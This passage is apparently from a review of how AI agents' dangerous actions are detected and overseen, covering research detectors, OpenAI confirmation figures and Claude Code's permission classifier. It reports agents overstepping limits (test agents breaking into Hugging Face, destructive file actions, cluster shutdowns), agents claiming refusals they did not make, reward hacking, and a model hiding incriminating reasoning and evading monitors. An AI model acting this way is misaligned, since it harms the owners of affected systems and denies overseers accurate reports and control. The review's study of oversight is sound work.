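This is a real test of transfer, and the detector lost about 20 percentage points on every new benchmark. On AgentDojo, its false-alarm rate was nearly eight times as high. The limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the thresholds, and here they evidently did not. The excellent result on SafetyDrift is also uncertain. All detection and false-alarm rates there are multiples of 1/27, so the test may have had as few as 27 dangerous and 27 safe runs.

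A run counts as caught even if the alarm comes after the first dangerous action. The detector raised an alarm before that action in 96.3% of dangerous runs on SafetyDrift, but in only 34.8% on ASSE-Security. An alarm at the dangerous action is still in time, because the detector checks each action before the agent carries it out. The published figures do not show how many of the remaining alarms came at the dangerous action and how many came too late.

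The detector takes about 25 milliseconds per check, while some detectors that ask a language model to reason about each action take several seconds. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, it reached a safety rate of 73% while the agent kept 90% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. The detector does not suggest a safer action after stopping one.

### Reading risk from inside the model

DreamGuard uses what the agent reads and does. A detector can also use the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes while it reasons. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tried to predict reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on examples of reward hacking, on harmless examples, or on mixtures of the two. A classifier learned to use activations to tell the versions trained only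 on reward hacking from those trained only on harmless examples.

They then let the models act in a text-based household game with added loopholes. For example, an agent could choose an easy grader or claim that it had finished.

| Training examples | Average activation score | Steps on which the agent used a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| Half and half | 0.89 | 45.0% |
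| Reward hacking only | 0.97 | 1.9% |

The model with the highest activation score hardly ever used a loophole. The score seems to identify a tendency to use loopholes, but whether the agent acts on it depends on the situation. Wilhelm and Kao therefore added information about how uncertain the model's next-word prediction was and about the context, such as the previous action and the available loopholes.

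For bad actions of any kind, this raised the AUC from 0.565 to 0.667, which is still low. The benefit is less clear for the use of loopholes, where the activation score alone had an AUC of 0.769 and the full set of features had 0.756. However, the average precision of the warnings was slightly higher when the activation score was combined with the model's indecision.

The warnings are hard to act on because loophole use is rare. Only 184 of 7,322 steps led to it. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest activation scores would catch about 125 of these but would also raise more than 1,300 false alarms.

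The classifier was trained on written answers, so applying it to the game already meant transferring it to a new kind of task. In a simulated online shop, the activation score and the model's indecision together predicted bad purchases with an AUC of 0.596, but there were only 30 such purchases. Wilhelm and Kao found weaker or less consistent results with two other model families.

### Checking whether an action can be undone

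An alternative to learned scores is to write down which actions are reversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did this for customer-service agents. For each tool that changes something, a person records which other tool could undo the change and what would be lost. Before the agent acts, the program looks for a sequence of actions that would restore the current state. It scores each step between 0 and 1 and blocks the agent's action if the lowest score is below 0.8.

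Suppose an agent tries to cancel a booking, and the only remedy is to book again and pay a fee. If the person gave the fee a loss of 0.3, the cancellation scores 0.7 and the program blocks it. An action with no remedy scores 0.

This check is close to the definition of a trap, but it ignores whether the user wants the action. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on airline, shop and telephone tasks. It improved the average result in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. In the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop tasks, one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The check can prevent many of the mistakes weak agents make, but it more often blocks correct actions when the agent is strong. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the check prevented.

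### Labels written by models, and agents that recognise a test

Many of these results depend on another language model. In ToolEmu, one model simulates the tools' outputs and a second judges whether the agent acted safely. Bonagiri and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge and also tested it as an agent. In *AgentAbstain*, models generated the tasks, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers and was also one of the agents tested.

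In the identification test, language models failed to recognise the danger in about 22% of the records they read. A model that serves as a judge may miss dangers in the same way, which would make an agent look safer than it is. An agent or verifier based on a similar model would tend to make the same mistakes. Tang and colleagues also used a language model to select their risky runs before checking them by hand. Dangers that this model missed never entered the tests, so the 22% figure may be too low.

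An agent's answer can also mislead a judge that reads nothing else. In *AgentAbstain*, agents acted and then claimed to have refused in 115 cases. A judge alone would have accepted all of them. The benchmark caught 98 because it also checked the record of tool calls for the forbidden action. Such checks are reliable where the dangerous action has a name, such as a bank transfer, but they cannot detect whether a report is misleading.

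Human review reduces the problem. Three people each rated a sample of 100 *AgentAbstain* pairs and considered 94% to 98% of them well designed. Faulty tasks therefore cannot explain why the best model failed on 40% of the pairs. For DreamGuard, a language model proposed the labels and two people reviewed them. The household game with loopholes and the gridworlds of EPO-Safe are simple enough that their rules can define what counts as dangerous, so they don't need model-written labels.

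An agent may also recognise that it is in a test, for example from invented bank accounts or implausibly risky requests. It might then be more careful than in real use, or less careful because nothing real is at stake. A safety score alone cannot distinguish these cases from ordinary behaviour. The paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* offer some protection because both look equally artificial, so the agent cannot work out which one to decline just by recognising the test. But recognising the test may still make the agent search harder for a reason to refuse.

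One of the gridworlds used for EPO-Safe tests whether an agent behaves well only when observed. Crossing a certain tile reduces the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, so such an agent would cross it only when the supervisor is absent. Judging by the scores, Claude usually crossed the tile in both cases when it had only a fixed prompt. It had apparently not understood that the tile was forbidden, so the test could not show whether it would have behaved differently when unobserved.

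Products also rely on confirmation prompts and permission classifiers, and records of their use come from work with real files and real users.

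## What systems in use show

The simplest safeguard in products is to have the model stop and ask the user before it takes a consequential action. OpenAI's system cards, the documents in which it reports a model's safety tests, include figures on how often its models do this.

### Asking before a consequential action

Operator was an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test in which a version without safeguards attempted 100 typical tasks, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. These five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

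OpenAI then trained Operator to ask the user for confirmation before completing actions such as purchases. On 607 tasks in 20 categories, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user notices it, so this estimate can be right only if users almost never approve mistakes out of habit.

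In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reran the test on a version of Operator built on a newer model, o3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report similar figures.

| System | Release | Asked when it should have | Asked before financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | Not reported |
| Operator with o3 | May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% |
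| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% |

Differences of two or three points mean little here. When OpenAI published the ChatGPT agent's results, it reported 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator, both lower than the figures it had given before. It also considers the ChatGPT agent's 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

As in the phone-agent test, these percentages cover only cases where the model should ask. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for confirmations. The closest figure is the share of harmless requests the agent refused, which fell from 30% to 13% between the two versions of Operator.

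On some websites, such as email services, OpenAI made Operator pause whenever the user became inactive or left the page, rather than relying on the model to ask the user. This kept a person present, but it didn't ensure that the person was paying attention.

### Protecting the user's files

A coding agent can destroy work with a single command. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's changes. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

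The GPT-5.5 card compares four models on the resulting test and on a harder one. In the harder test, the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's changes intact.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Preserved the user's work in the harder test | Undid its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 18% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 8% | 1% |
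| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 57% | 52% |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test, which closely resembles its training, but did worse than its predecessor on the second. Learning to leave a user's edits alone apparently did not teach it to distinguish those edits from its own when it had to delete something. OpenAI later trained its agents on that task as well, but GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of the deliberately harder tests. OpenAI gives no sample size for either test.

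### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change by default. In early 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is compatible with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in a hundred were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read some requests, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

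An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

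An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding human review to the classifier would still have left 110 misses.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so real users may be more careful. But even if they were much more careful, many dangerous actions would still go ahead. If an agent asks the user before 92% of dangerous actions, as Operator did, and the user rejects 13.6% of those, the prompts stop only 12.5% of all dangerous actions. If users rejected half, the prompts would stop 46%.

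Many users also avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### A classifier in place of the user

In auto mode, a classifier takes over most approvals. Actions that only read files skip it, and so do edits inside the project folder, which a user can normally reverse. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding.

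Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before August's changes.

| Test set | Sample | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

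The 17% is the most relevant miss rate but also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, although the request didn't mention overwriting anything. A detector for products therefore has to judge both what an action could destroy and what the user has authorised.

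*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested this weak point directly, using tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target or the extent of the possible damage is not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test covered 253 actions. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 dangerous ones (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%).

File edits that skip the classifier explain part of this result. Even among the kinds of action it does check, the classifier missed 70.3%. Miss rates depend heavily on the choice of cases, so this figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. The study deliberately chose ambiguous requests, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work.

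Anthropic later gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had supplied synthetic attacks for this work and then tested the classifier on a second set that Anthropic had not seen. In that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

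### What the reviewer is allowed to read

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. An agent could otherwise persuade the classifier that a dangerous action was safe, and tool outputs such as web pages could contain instructions meant to mislead it. Including the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

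A drawback of this design is that if an agent cancels a computing job by name, the classifier can't detect whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which OpenAI uses for its coding agent, Codex. A second agent approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of the coding agent's isolated workspace. OpenAI says this reviewer typically sees tool outputs and the coding agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning.

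A reviewer may add less as agents improve. Tenten, a website for software developers, gives figures from an OpenAI safety test of computer use. GPT-5.6 Sol showed unintended behaviour in 22.0% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. With Auto-review, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%, so the reviewer removed about four-fifths of Sol's errors but only a quarter of Astra's. One possible reason is that a better agent's remaining errors are also harder for a reviewer to recognise.

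### Agents that stop and users who interrupt

An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares such stops with interruptions by users in 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

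Few of these stops were about danger. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were requests for approval before an action. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%). Anthropic also notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

People supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But users who have switched off approvals have to interrupt to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have rejected when asked to approve it. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore come from having approvals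 off rather than from closer attention.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents built on its models. Claude classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible.

More recent models may ask users more questions. OpenAI says in its developer guide that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when the answer could change the result, and warns that it may stop when the user expects it to continue.

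### A real company in the path of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to find out how they were being scored.

The assigned task in this test was to break into computers, so a detector could not have relied on recognising an attack. The same command can be legitimate against a practice target and a crime against a company. An agent that treats everything it can reach as part of the exercise has no reason to rate an attack on the company as more dangerous. The difference is who owns the target and whether the owner agreed, and the detector has to get this information from outside the agent. Claude Code's classifier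 has a setting for this, a list of trusted systems that by default contains only the current code repository.

OpenAI later built a test, based on the incident, that gives the agent a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known type of failure, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

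In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade those monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI attributes the drop in flags to better alignment, but the monitors could also have missed more misbehaviour.

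### Take-overs in self-driving cars

Tests of self-driving cars produced similar records before language-model agents existed. During tests on public roads, a safety driver can take over from the software, which is called a disengagement. Companies testing in California have filed annual reports of disengagements, and people often compare the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

That comparison is unreliable because the figure depends on the roads and the driver as well as the software. A company that tests on quiet motorways will report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre, and a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. A company could also improve its record by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make its tests more dangerous.

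Researchers have also trained networks to predict take-overs from the seconds of driving before them. The driver's decision provides the label, as the overseer's did in the Atari experiments, so the network learns when drivers become worried, even if the car would have handled the situation by itself. It gets no warning label for dangers the driver overlooked. Once the driver takes over, nobody can observe what the software would have done next. Researchers can continue the scene in a simulator, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts the car and the other traffic.

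### Harm that the records leave out

In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and auto mode's classifier blocked it. A log of blocked actions shows that the classifier intervened, but not how many of the other actions would have caused harm.

Comparisons between groups of users can also mislead. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

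Those percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Detected harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead. Users also choose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes in person, so manual sessions may include riskier work. Assigning the mode at random and grading a sample of all sessions would avoid both problems.

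Most of these figures come from companies reporting on their own products. Outside testing makes the figures more credible, but a company may still commission a test that reveals little about the detector. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.
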